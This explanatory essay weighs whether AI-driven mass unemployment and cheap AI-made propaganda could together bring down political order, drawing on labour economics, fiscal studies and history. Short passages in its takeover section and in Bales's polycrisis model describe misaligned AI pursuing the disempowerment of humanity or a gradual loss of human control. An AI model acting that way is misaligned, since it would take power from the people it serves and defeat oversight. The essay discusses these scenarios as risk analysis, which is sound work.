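# Mass Unemployment and Mass-Produced Propaganda: Could AI Cause Societal Collapse Through Both Together?

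## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A loose collection of writers argues that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring down a society's political order without any machine seizing power. In their account, AI puts large numbers of people out of work and, at the same time, makes persuasive political messages, many of them false, nearly free to produce. People who have lost their livelihoods and can no longer agree on basic facts then turn on their institutions or stop defending them. The argument draws on labour economics, research on persuasion and the history of the 1930s. It is less well known than the fear that an AI system will take control for itself.

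Laid out in order, the argument has five steps:

1. AI displaces workers faster than new work appears.
2. AI makes persuasive political content cheap and abundant.
3. The two pressures worsen each other.
4. Political order breaks down.
5. The breakdown is severe and lasting enough to count as a catastrophe.

Few people who accept part of this argument defend all of it, and each step can fail on its own. New kinds of work may appear as fast as old ones disappear, as they did after earlier waves of mechanisation. Propaganda may become cheaper to produce without becoming effective, if its main limit was always people's attention. Job loss and propaganda may each do harm without making the other worse, or may even work against each other, since a public that trusts nothing it reads is hard to mobilise. Governments may survive both by paying the unemployed or arresting them. A political breakdown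 may also last only a decade or two, which would be terrible for those who live through it but would fall short of step 5.

If someone gives each of the five steps a 70% chance, given that the steps before it have happened, the whole chain has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 50% a step the answer is 3%, and at 90% it is 59%, so moderate differences in confidence produce very different conclusions. These numbers are only illustrations, and they don't measure the total risk of political breakdown, because mass joblessness might topple a government without any help from propaganda. Refuting step 3 would defeat this argument without ruling out that simpler possibility.

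### What the terms mean

Mass unemployment here means joblessness of roughly a fifth or more of the workforce lasting for years, as in the worst-hit countries of the 1930s. The official unemployment rate can miss part of it. American statisticians count anyone without a job who has recently looked for one, whether or not they draw benefits. The forum essay *Labor Participation is a High-Priority AI Alignment Risk* wrongly states that the rate counts only people who draw benefits. Because people who give up looking drop out of the rate, economists also watch labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

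An occupation is AI-exposed if current AI systems can do or speed up many of its tasks. Exposure doesn't necessarily lead to displacement. A radiologist whose software drafts the reports has an exposed job, whether the hospital responds by firing half the department or by processing twice as many scans.

Propaganda is communication, true or false, organised to move a population towards a political end. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, and misinformation is the same kind of content spread without that intent. Step 2 concerns all propaganda, not just disinformation, because a campaign made entirely of accurate stories about layoffs could damage a government as much as an invented one, and fact-checking could not refute it.

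Step 3 depends on an interaction effect, which is the extra harm two pressures do together, beyond the sum of what each does alone. If job loss alone would lower public support for a government by 10 points and propaganda alone would lower it by 5, but the two together would lower it by 25, the interaction effect is the extra 10. Some versions of the argument add a feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. An interaction can exist without a loop, but a loop is the more alarming claim because it implies that things keep getting worse without any new outside pressure.

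A useful term for step 4 is state capacity, which means a government's ability to raise taxes, keep order, deliver services and carry out its decisions. Political order can break down whether state capacity is high or low. Democracy has failed in both an efficient dictatorship and a country with no working government, but the two have little else in common.

### The ladder of outcomes

"Collapse" covers several outcomes of very different severity.

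| Outcome | What happens | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest | Riots, strikes or political violence leave the system of government standing | France's yellow vest protests, 2018–19 |
| Democratic breakdown | Rule that voters cannot remove replaces elected, constrained government | Chile after the coup of 1973 |
| State failure | A government loses the ability to keep order or perform basic functions in much of its territory | Somalia after 1991 |
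| Societal collapse | A society rapidly and lastingly loses its institutions, its economic complexity and usually much of its population | The Maya cities of the southern lowlands, around the ninth century |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity dies out, or permanently loses most of what it could have achieved | None |

Each step up this ladder needs its own cause. Chile's dictatorship ran a strong state, and Chileans voted it out in a 1988 plebiscite. Somalia lost its central government, but Somali traders and telephone companies stayed in business. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but it did not permanently limit what Europeans could later do. Some writers accept that the steps are not automatic and make a weaker claim about the top rung. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen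 (2022) treat AI's effects on power and information as risk factors for an existential catastrophe rather than as one in themselves.

Others move up the ladder by changing a word. In April 2024 the Japanese telecoms company NTT and the newspaper group Yomiuri Shimbun issued a joint manifesto calling for legal limits on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The manifesto, NTT's *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI* (2024), warns that in the worst case "democracy and social order could collapse, resulting in wars." That sentence combines democratic breakdown, something like state failure, and international conflict, all because people stop trusting one another and lose the incentive to produce reliable information. Fortune (2024) then described the warning as being about "the collapse of society as we know it". The claim went from distrust to the fourth rung across the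 manifesto and the news story without any new evidence.

*AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 1/6*, an essay from about 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, makes a more elaborate case. It distinguishes civilisational risk from existential risk, and puts the chance that Western civilisation collapses at 31% by 2033 and 92% by 2070 if AI systems stay badly aligned with human interests. The essay defines "collapse" as any one of hyperinflation, civil war or a fall in life expectancy below 65, and rates hyperinflation the most likely. One of its examples of hyperinflation is Poland in 1989, which was leaving communism and went on to grow for decades. American life expectancy was still below 65 in 1940. The 31% is largely a forecast of hyperinflation, which would be bad, but most countries that have been through it kept their institutions or rebuilt them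 within a generation.

### How this differs from an AI takeover

The usual argument that AI will take over depends on the AI having goals of its own. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* claims, roughly, that disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of goals a misaligned AI might have, so such an AI will try to do it, and will succeed if it is capable enough by 2100.

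The five steps do not depend on such goals. Employers buy AI because it is cheaper than staff, and political operatives use it because they want to win. A perfectly obedient system would serve both groups. Technical work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, could therefore succeed completely without preventing this kind of disaster. For the same reason, evidence of AI systems deceiving or disobeying people, however worrying, is of little help in judging whether the five steps are sound.

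Grace (2026) disputes this separation in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, arguing that if AI agents are better than people at everything and want different things, people will lose out as workers, investors and persuaders. On this view, unemployment is the most visible part of a general loss of influence, and AI's superior competence causes both the job loss and the loss of persuasive power. But the argument assumes agents with their own goals. If machines only obey, whoever owns the persuasive ones gains influence. Grace also concedes that if people lost only the influence they get through employment, the result would be an excruciating upheaval but probably not extinction. This matters for step 5, which has to reach catastrophe without hostile agents.

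An intermediate position is that people might hand over the economy and other crucial parts of society bit by bit, with no sudden power grab. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles takes this view of job loss. Like the five-step argument, it describes a slow process with no villain, but here the fear is that people lose control of a society that may go on running smoothly without them.

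### From Wiener to the open letters

Both halves of the argument appear in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), by the mathematician who coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The first industrial revolution had devalued human muscle, and Wiener expected a second to devalue routine judgement in both offices and factories. He argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its terms. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke".

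Wiener thought the new machines would take ten to twenty years to come into full use, or less than five if the United States went to war with Russia. A news report from just before publication, reposted by the website Afflictor, made the forecast conditional, saying the depression would come if the nation misused the machines. Time's *Come the Revolution* gave a starker version, in which the unemployment crisis would threaten the stability of society, and noted that others had dismissed Wiener as an alarmist. So steps 1 and 4 had already been published, but without propaganda connecting them.

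The forecast did not come true in the time it gave, as American unemployment stayed below 8% through the 1950s and 1960s. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener nonetheless called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural", in a year when about one American worker in twenty was out of a job. The failure is decent evidence against trusting anyone's timetable, but weaker evidence against the mechanism, because computers then could do very little of the judging Wiener had in mind.

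The other half of the argument comes a chapter later and starts from an idea of Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar. Reviewing Wiener's earlier book *Cybernetics* in Le Monde in December 1948, he imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would collect data on production, markets and opinion and predict people's likely behaviour, making the state the best-informed player in every game its citizens played. The state could then beat any opponent by offering a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. Dubarle doubted that the machine was close, because the rules of human affairs keep changing as people react to them, as they did when pollsters failed to predict the 1948 American election. He thought prediction could become stable if the mass of players stayed ignorant while a skilled player exploited them and perhaps paralysed their consciousness, or if they had enough goodwill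 to leave decisions to a privileged few. The first possibility is close to what people now fear from AI propaganda.

Wiener considered Dubarle's machine much too crude to take over. He thought the real danger was that some group of people would use such machines to control the rest, or that political leaders would adopt techniques just as mechanical. He did not connect this danger to the unemployment he discussed in the previous chapter, and he begins the chapter containing the machine by turning to problems that have "nothing whatever to do with our factory system".

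The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the connection almost seventy years later in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He observes that twentieth-century workers could turn their importance to the economy into political power, whereas an elite that no longer needs people's labour has less reason to listen to them. By 2050, he suggests, there may be a "useless class" that cannot retrain fast enough to keep up with successive waves of automation. The same technology also makes people easier to watch and manipulate, with bots that play on their fears and hatreds on behalf of a human elite, so elections might continue while that elite manipulates how people vote.

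The evidence for this is thin. Harari reads the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016 as revolts by people who feared becoming irrelevant, but he grants that how much technology was to blame is debatable. The main model for the future of work is chess, where computers first beat people, then worked well alongside them, and then played just as well without their help. Unlike chess, most jobs don't have fixed rules or a clear winner.

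The larger difficulty for the five-step argument is that Harari's version ends in a digital dictatorship that monitors everyone, with AI that obeys its masters and never rebels. On the ladder, that is democratic breakdown, with a state stronger than the one it replaced. Manipulation in this version keeps redundant people quiet. Unemployment and manipulation therefore partly cancel out as causes of disorder, even as they combine to destroy democracy. Dubarle had seen the same two possibilities in 1948, endless turbulence or an all-powerful state.

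The most widely read statement of the two worries lists them together but doesn't link them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, called for a halt of at least six months in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its four questions are whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilisation. The letter also treats the remedies separately, with watermarks for synthetic content and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. A critical reply, AI as Normal Technology's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, argued that misinformation and effects on labour were real problems, but not in the way the letter implied.

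Other texts describe only one of the two pressures. NTT and the Yomiuri expect AI to raise productivity modestly and see all the danger in the information system. The Yomiuri, as a newspaper group, has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, and the manifesto asks for stronger copyright protection. *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 1/6* also focuses on information. It adopts the fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun's view that empires fall when social cohesion decays, and argues that social media algorithms and language models speed up the decay.

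*Labor Participation is a High-Priority AI Alignment Risk* is mostly about unemployment. Its author gives a 30% to 50% chance of sustained unemployment of 20% or more within twenty years, and expects this to destabilise politics and weaken the institutions that would have to respond to a dangerous AI. "Targeted disinformation" appears once, in a list of other things that might also weaken them. The author then goes from unemployment to a death toll, skipping most of the steps between. He or she takes an estimate that each extra percentage point of unemployment raises mortality by about 2%, applies it to unemployment above 30% worldwide, and arrives at as many as a hundred million deaths. But that estimate comes from ordinary recessions, which are far milder than this scenario. Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, likewise links mass AI unemployment to political violence through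 job loss alone.

Academic writers also mostly list the risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 papers and sorts the dangers they describe into thirteen categories, with separate ones for economy, information and democracy. It notes that the risks may amplify one another, but it aims only to describe the literature and does not judge how plausible the risks are. Two philosophers go further and treat the combination itself as the danger. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a "perfect storm" in which several AI risks converge to destabilise society. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth do more damage together than they would separately.

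## How are job loss and propaganda supposed to make each other worse?

Bales's polycrisis threat model consists of three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause damage in several distinct ways. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms will have a large interaction effect. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the harms and their interaction together will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, whether through extreme concentration of power, gradual loss of human control or an AI takeover.

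The argument depends on a picture of the next few decades that Bales assumes without defending. In this picture, power stays spread among many governments and companies. Change speeds up, but people can keep pace, at least with the help of AI tools. AI agents become common, but none pursues a goal without limit, as the hypothetical machine that conquers the world to make paperclips does. AI keeps improving and spreads through the economy, armies and laboratories. The five-step argument depends on much the same assumptions, because it too has to work without a hostile machine.

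Under HARMS, Bales lists seven kinds of damage: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lost jobs and wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. He allows that unemployment might rise only temporarily if new kinds of work appear, and he thinks disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. HARMS can hold even if several of the seven never happen, but an argument built on job loss and propaganda needs both.

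For INTERACTION, Bales could have gone through the harms pair by pair, and he briefly suggests that people alienated by inequality might be more susceptible to disinformation. He prefers a general mechanism, which is that some harms weaken a society's ability to respond to all the others. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality damage the social contract. People who feel shut out turn against those in charge, and the unrest reduces state capacity.
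- Dealing with one harm uses up the capacity to deal with the next. Covid took up so much of Britain's government, medical and scientific effort that at its peak the health system had little to spare.
- Rich people can buy their way out of many harms, with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power to act have the least reason to.
- Disinformation degrades the information environment. People believe false things, distrust true ones, and can't agree on what the problem is.

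This reasoning is sensible but very general. It would also apply to a country hit by AI job loss and an earthquake. It is a reason to expect some interaction between almost any two large harms, but it doesn't suggest that the interaction between job loss and propaganda is big.

Bales also deliberately leaves AI's benefits and other offsetting effects out of his scenario. He mentions that AI might strengthen cyber defence, help to detect disinformation or increase state capacity, and that harms can offset each other, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. But he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong, which he compares to NASA working out how a space mission might fail, and he claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study. This is a fair way to decide what to investigate, but it can't show how likely the scenario is, because even electricity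 would look alarming if we listed the ways it could make things worse and left out the offsetting effects.

### Kasirzadeh's 2040

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a similar process with more events. She distinguishes decisive risk, where a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk, where many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, also uses the accumulative category and places both mass unemployment and "epistemic erosion" in it.

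Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared, because AI systems handle even their own maintenance. Governments have tried a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes have kept it too small. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of accumulated distrust make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

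A cyberattack triggers the collapse in this story, and neither job loss nor propaganda causes the attack. They make society brittle beforehand, but we can't tell from the story how much brittleness each one adds, or whether a blackout on three continents would have been ruinous anyway. Kasirzadeh presents it as a thought experiment and says the next step is to build dynamic models and check them against historical data and controlled experiments. She answers the objection that the process is too complex to predict by saying that the complexity is an advantage, since it points to what needs monitoring. But monitoring is useful only if someone knows what level of which indicator is dangerous, and she leaves setting those thresholds to other work.

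So the general case rests on the individual links. There are five worth separating, and they vary a lot in quality.

### Grievance and scapegoats

People who have lost their jobs want to know who is to blame. Propaganda can give them an answer, such as immigrants, a foreign power or a corrupt government, and that answer appeals more to someone who has just been laid off than to someone with a secure job. Accepting it turns a private misfortune into political anger.

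Research on revolutions offers some support for this. A commenter on Peter Turchin's essay *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* quotes the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who decided that his early work had understated the role of ideology in starting revolutions. In his later view, people suffering hardship also need a story to revolt, one in which the rulers are evil and change is noble and achievable. Without such a story, their distress tends to stay "diffuse and fractured".

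The same passage contains the best objection. Goldstone's story has to appeal to many people at once, whereas AI propaganda's main advantage is that it can tell every audience something different. If redundant accountants blame foreign software companies and redundant drivers blame environmentalists, they will be angry but won't form much of a movement. Unemployed people may also withdraw from politics altogether. In Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed at the start of the Depression, researchers found that people read fewer newspapers and dropped out of political organisations, despite having more free time. Demagogues have also always found scapegoats without AI, so even if job loss does make people more receptive, AI propaganda adds to the danger only to the extent that a shortage of messages was limiting it.

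### Disagreement about remedies

Mass unemployment is much less dangerous if a government responds well to it, which usually requires a majority to agree on what to do. Propaganda could prevent that agreement by persuading people that the job losses aren't real, that the victims deserve them, or that any proposed relief is a plot by the other side. This would be one example of the degraded information environment that Bales describes.

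Propagandists could exploit disagreement over how to support people who lose their jobs. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work. Guaranteed public jobs were the choice of 39%, while 31% chose a monthly cash payment for everyone, 24% weren't sure and only 6% wanted the government to provide no general help. The first two groups, 70% of respondents, agreed that the government should help, but a campaign that set them against each other could leave both with nothing.

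Governments have also agreed on relief in poor conditions. In March 2020, when the US was bitterly divided and false claims about the virus were already spreading, the Senate voted 96–0 for a package worth about $2 trillion. But everyone could see that emergency, and most people expected it to end. Permanent redistribution from the owners of AI to people without work would have determined and well-funded opponents, who might well block it by lobbying alone. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, corporate resistance and political constraints limit the basic income, and she doesn't need propaganda to explain it. This link is probably real, but it is hard to say how often propaganda would change the outcome.

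### The shrinking tax base

This link has the most research behind it. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND Corporation study (Price and Suresh, 2026), reports that individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 84% of US federal revenue in 2024. Some of that comes from dividends and capital gains, so the share that depends on work is lower. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) warns that if machines replace workers, tax bases may erode just when governments most need money to redistribute. *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies* (Humayoon, 2025), an untested list of nine feedback loops posted on an EU public forum, calls this the redistribution paradox.

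Tax revenue can shrink as a share of output even while the economy grows. Most rich countries tax labour more heavily than capital, so this happens whenever income moves from wages to profits. The loss is the gap between the two tax rates multiplied by the size of the shift. For example, if a hypothetical government takes 40% of wages and 20% of capital income, and 5% of national income moves from workers to owners, it loses 20% of that 5%, or 1% of national income.

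*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union using realistic figures. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, yet the deficit grows by nearly 1% of output, because the tax base shifts towards capital and people want better health care and schools as they get richer. If governments freeze public services, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of output. The model has no unemployment, because everyone displaced from one task moves to another, so a real wave of job losses would probably strain public finances more.

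However, a government that collects a smaller share of a much larger economy can still raise more money. In a rapid-growth scenario from the Yale Budget Lab, described in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), AI adds up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, about half of what it would add if labour and capital kept their present shares of income. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that a very large productivity boost could cut deficits by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but that side effects, including support for displaced workers, could cancel more than half of that improvement.

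ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from a think tank that opposes new taxes on AI, goes further. It calculates that labour's share of US income would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year to reduce tax revenue at all, and to about 21% by the tenth year to keep it below its starting level. The calculation overstates the revenue loss in one way, since it counts no extra tax on the income that moves to capital. But it assumes that the economy keeps growing at its usual pace, and the growth rate it uses appears to include inflation, so it tests only whether revenue falls in dollars. With 2% annual inflation, a government whose revenue stayed flat for ten years would lose about 18% of its purchasing power, but the test would show no loss. The test also leaves out how much more the government would need to spend.

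Dynan and colleagues offer the strongest objection, because they include job losses. In their harshest scenario, AI adds a full percentage point a year to productivity growth, all the extra income goes to capital owners in the top fifth of the population, unemployment ends up 2 points higher, and labour force participation ends up 4 points lower. After thirty years, US federal debt is still lower than it would have been without AI, by 49% of GDP. If the same gains had gone to workers as well as owners within the top fifth, debt would have been lower by 94% of GDP. The shift to capital therefore adds substantially to the debt, but growth reduces it by more.

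That scenario is far from mass unemployment, since it removes 6% of workers gradually over three decades. Much of the improvement also comes from government spending growing more slowly than the rest of the economy, partly because existing pensions rise only with prices. The authors warn that the improvement may be partly illusory if politicians let spending keep up, and a government facing millions of newly jobless voters would be under heavy pressure to do so. Price and Suresh examine a faster scenario, in which AI displaces 10% of the workforce, and find that federal revenue is highly vulnerable. Taxes on companies' higher profits would not replace the lost revenue unless the corporate tax rate roughly doubled.

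The speed of job loss therefore matters more than the total. Slow displacement with strong growth probably leaves governments richer, while sudden job losses could leave them short of money for years, though they could borrow in the meantime. This connects to propaganda only because fixing the shortfall requires political decisions. Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely more on consumption taxes. A new tax on shopping would be easy to campaign against when many people have just lost their jobs, even if the money came back to them as benefits.

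### Disorder and jobs

For job loss and propaganda to make each other worse, distrust must also lead to further job loss. Bales sketches a feedback loop in a footnote, in which disinformation disrupts the way society functions, the disruption raises unemployment, unemployment increases alienation, and alienation makes people more susceptible to disinformation. Disruption can raise unemployment because companies that fear riots, expropriation or a sudden change of government put off building and hiring.

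Another loop runs entirely inside the economy. When a firm replaces workers with machines, those workers spend less, but mostly at other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this with N firms, each of which bears only 1/N of the demand loss its automation causes. In a market with ten firms, rivals bear nine-tenths of that loss, so all ten may automate more than is good for them as a group. A tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it causes rivals, would correct this.

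The problem with the political version is that disorder has to be severe before it destroys many jobs. French unemployment fell in 2019 despite months of yellow vest protests that had begun the previous autumn. Disorder might also slow the automation that caused it. Data centres are expensive, fixed in place and need a lot of electricity, so a country too unstable for new factories is probably too unstable for new data centres. The link from disorder to job loss is the weakest of the five for a rich country early in a crisis, and it limits how strong the whole loop can be.

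### Frustrated graduates

Turchin, a complexity scientist, supplies the last link, and Bales draws on his work for the damaged social contract. Turchin thinks that poor people's misery seldom causes revolutions by itself. It needs leaders, who usually come from what he calls elite overproduction, when a society produces many more people who expect elite positions than it has positions to give them. Those who miss out have the education and connections to organise against the system. Earlier machines mainly hurt workers without degrees, whose discontent, he says, went into voting for populists. Turchin expects AI to be far more destabilising because it threatens graduates, and lawyers above all. The United States went from 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 to 4 in 2010, and he cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were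 all lawyers. (So, as he says, were Lincoln and Gandhi.)

Turchin's reputation owes a lot to his 2010 forecast in the journal Nature that the United States and Western Europe were heading for instability. Minding the Campus' *Degrees of Discontent* (2026) recalls the forecast and the criticism it attracted. One broad forecast that proved roughly right is weak evidence for a theory of history. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, objects that Turchin keeps changing what "elite" means. If it means people with degrees, Mounk argues, they are doing well. His figures, from around 2024, show about 5% unemployment among recent American graduates and a median household income of $117,600 for people with a bachelor's degree. If it means novelists, professors and senators, there have always been too many candidates. Mounk adds that most Donald Trump voters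 were not disappointed academics. Turchin concedes, in reply to a comment, that the number of Americans at the most rebellious age is now falling, though he doesn't consider that the main driver.

But Mounk accepts that the mechanism has worked elsewhere. In 1960, South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and he agrees that such mismatches have repeatedly proved destabilising. His main objection is that today's American graduates can find decent work, but large-scale automation of office jobs would change that. His critique therefore seriously weakens Turchin's account of the recent past, but it weakens the forecast about AI less. A frustrated graduate with AI tools could produce a propaganda campaign that once required a whole party office, though the government and its supporters would have the same tools.

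### Putting numbers on it

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country's chance of political breakdown over ten years is 1% with neither mass job loss nor heavy AI propaganda, 4% with job loss only, 2% with propaganda only, and 12% with both. Job loss alone adds 3 points to the baseline and propaganda alone adds 1, so if their effects simply added up, the risk with both would be 5%. The interaction is the remaining 7 points. If the risk with both were only 4%, the interaction would be −1 point, and the two pressures would partly offset each other.

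Whether the two pressures "interact" depends partly on the choice of scale. In this example, job loss multiplies the baseline risk by four and propaganda doubles it, so someone who expects risks to multiply would predict 8% with both and see no interaction. Bales's definition compares the combined risk with the sum of its parts, so it would still count 3 percentage points of interaction. People can therefore agree on every risk and still disagree about whether the pressures interact. It is clearer to ask for the risk with neither pressure, with each alone, and with both. Few countries in history have had both pressures and been otherwise ordinary.

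Suppose each trip round the feedback loop between job loss and propaganda adds *g* times the harm added by the trip before. The total harm is then the first shock multiplied by 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ and so on, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below 1. At *g* = 0.5 the total is twice the original harm, and at 0.8 it is five times. If *g* is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it.

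For a single loop, *g* is the product of the effects at each link. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one extra point of unemployment lowers trust in government by 2 points, each lost point of trust cuts investment by 0.5%, and each 1% cut in investment adds 0.3 points to unemployment. Then *g* is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3, and a 10-point rise in unemployment ends up as about 14. One weak link is enough to keep *g* small. But the *g* values of separate loops that lead back to unemployment add together, so a second loop with a *g* of 0.5 would bring the total to 0.8. This is the best mathematical reason to worry about many moderate harms at once.

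Measuring *g* would mean estimating each of these links. Researchers could follow workers at factories that closed and at similar ones that stayed open, show both groups the same political messages, and see whether the first group is easier to persuade. They could also test whether such messages reduce support for unemployment relief, and track how hiring responds to political turmoil that has no economic cause. For the fiscal side, Humayoon suggests tracking how much tax revenue rises when GDP does. Nobody has combined such estimates for this loop, and they would have to be precise to be useful, since an estimate of 0.6 plus or minus 0.3 covers everything from a 1.4-fold increase to a tenfold one. The links may also strengthen as conditions get worse, in which case measurements from calm years would underestimate *g*.

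Several things push *g* down. Unemployment benefits keep people spending after they lose their jobs, and central banks can cut interest rates. Elections let angry voters remove a government without removing the system. Persuasion has limits too, because a campaign can't convert the same person twice and people have limited time to read. The harm also takes time to build. With *g* at 0.8, the first shock and the next four rounds produce about two-thirds of the eventual harm, so if each round takes two years, a government has eight years to act before the harm reaches that level. Unemployment benefits are the most exposed to AI, since a sudden wave of job loss would drive up their cost while cutting the wages that help pay for them.

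## Can AI cause mass unemployment, and is it doing so?

People have feared sudden mass job loss since the first power looms, yet machines have never kept a fifth of a country's workers idle for years. The mass unemployment of the 1930s came from a collapse in banking and spending. Anyone who argues that AI could cause mass unemployment therefore has to give a reason to think it will differ from looms, tractors and earlier computers. Economists can explain fairly precisely what protected workers in those cases.

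### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Making and selling a shirt, for example, takes design, yarn production, weaving, dyeing, bookkeeping and sales. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, and this "displacement effect" always lowers the share of output that goes to wages. But automation also has a "productivity effect": it makes production cheaper, so the economy produces more and employers need more people for the tasks machines can't do. New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, such as the programming and database work that arrived with computers. This "reinstatement effect" raises both the demand for labour and the share of output that goes to wages.

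The wage bill, the total employers pay their workers, equals output multiplied by labour's share of it. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers get 60%. If automation cuts their share to 50% and raises output to 110, the wage bill falls from 60 to 55. If output rises to 130 instead, the wage bill rises to 65. Workers as a group are therefore more likely to lose from automation that raises output only a little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such automation "so-so technologies". One of their examples is automated customer service, which replaces staff but probably adds little productivity because the service is poor. By the same logic, an AI system only slightly cheaper than the clerks it replaces would be the worst kind for total employment.

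American farming went through all of this in the nineteenth century. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of farm output fell from 33% to 17%, at a time when farming made up a third of the economy. Demand for labour still grew, because activity moved into industry, where labour's share was higher and rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. For more recent decades, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate how much each effect added to or took from the American wage bill per person:

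| Yearly effect | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Total growth, including smaller effects | 2.5% | 1.33% |

New tasks almost exactly offset displacement in the first period but offset only half of it in the second. These estimates are indirect, because Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement from falls in an industry's labour share that wages and capital costs can't explain. Weaker unions or more powerful employers could therefore look like automation. The three decades in which displacement exceeded new tasks showed up mostly as slow growth in pay, and American unemployment was only about 4% in 2017.

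Nothing in the model guarantees that new tasks will keep coming, or that people will be the ones who do them.

### When demand for labour falls for good

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to perform every task that people can. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises each year. On this view, even a new job combines old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, involves deciding what you want, typing, reading and judging the result. A new job protects workers only if some of its tasks are still above the threshold.

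Wages then depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Labour stays scarce as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below K/(K + L), where L is the amount of labour and K is the amount of capital, measured so that one unit does as much automated work as one unit of labour. This threshold is 50% when there are equal amounts of each, and about 91% when there is ten times as much capital as labour. Above it, there aren't enough human-only tasks to employ everyone, so some people compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. Building more machines raises the threshold because it increases demand for people to do the tasks machines can't.

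Wages can fall abruptly. In one example, there is ten times as much capital as labour, and tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. A long period of rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers are safe.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
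|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, with some always left | They keep rising with output, at roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but with a long tail of hard ones left | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

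In this model, demand for labour falls permanently if machines can do everything, if the remaining human tasks disappear faster than the economy can add capital, or if an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, holds back investment. When the business-as-usual scenario includes such an input, wages peak after about ten years. Society could prevent the fall in demand by reserving enough jobs for people, as it might with priests and judges. Automating research would also help, because faster technical progress raises wages.

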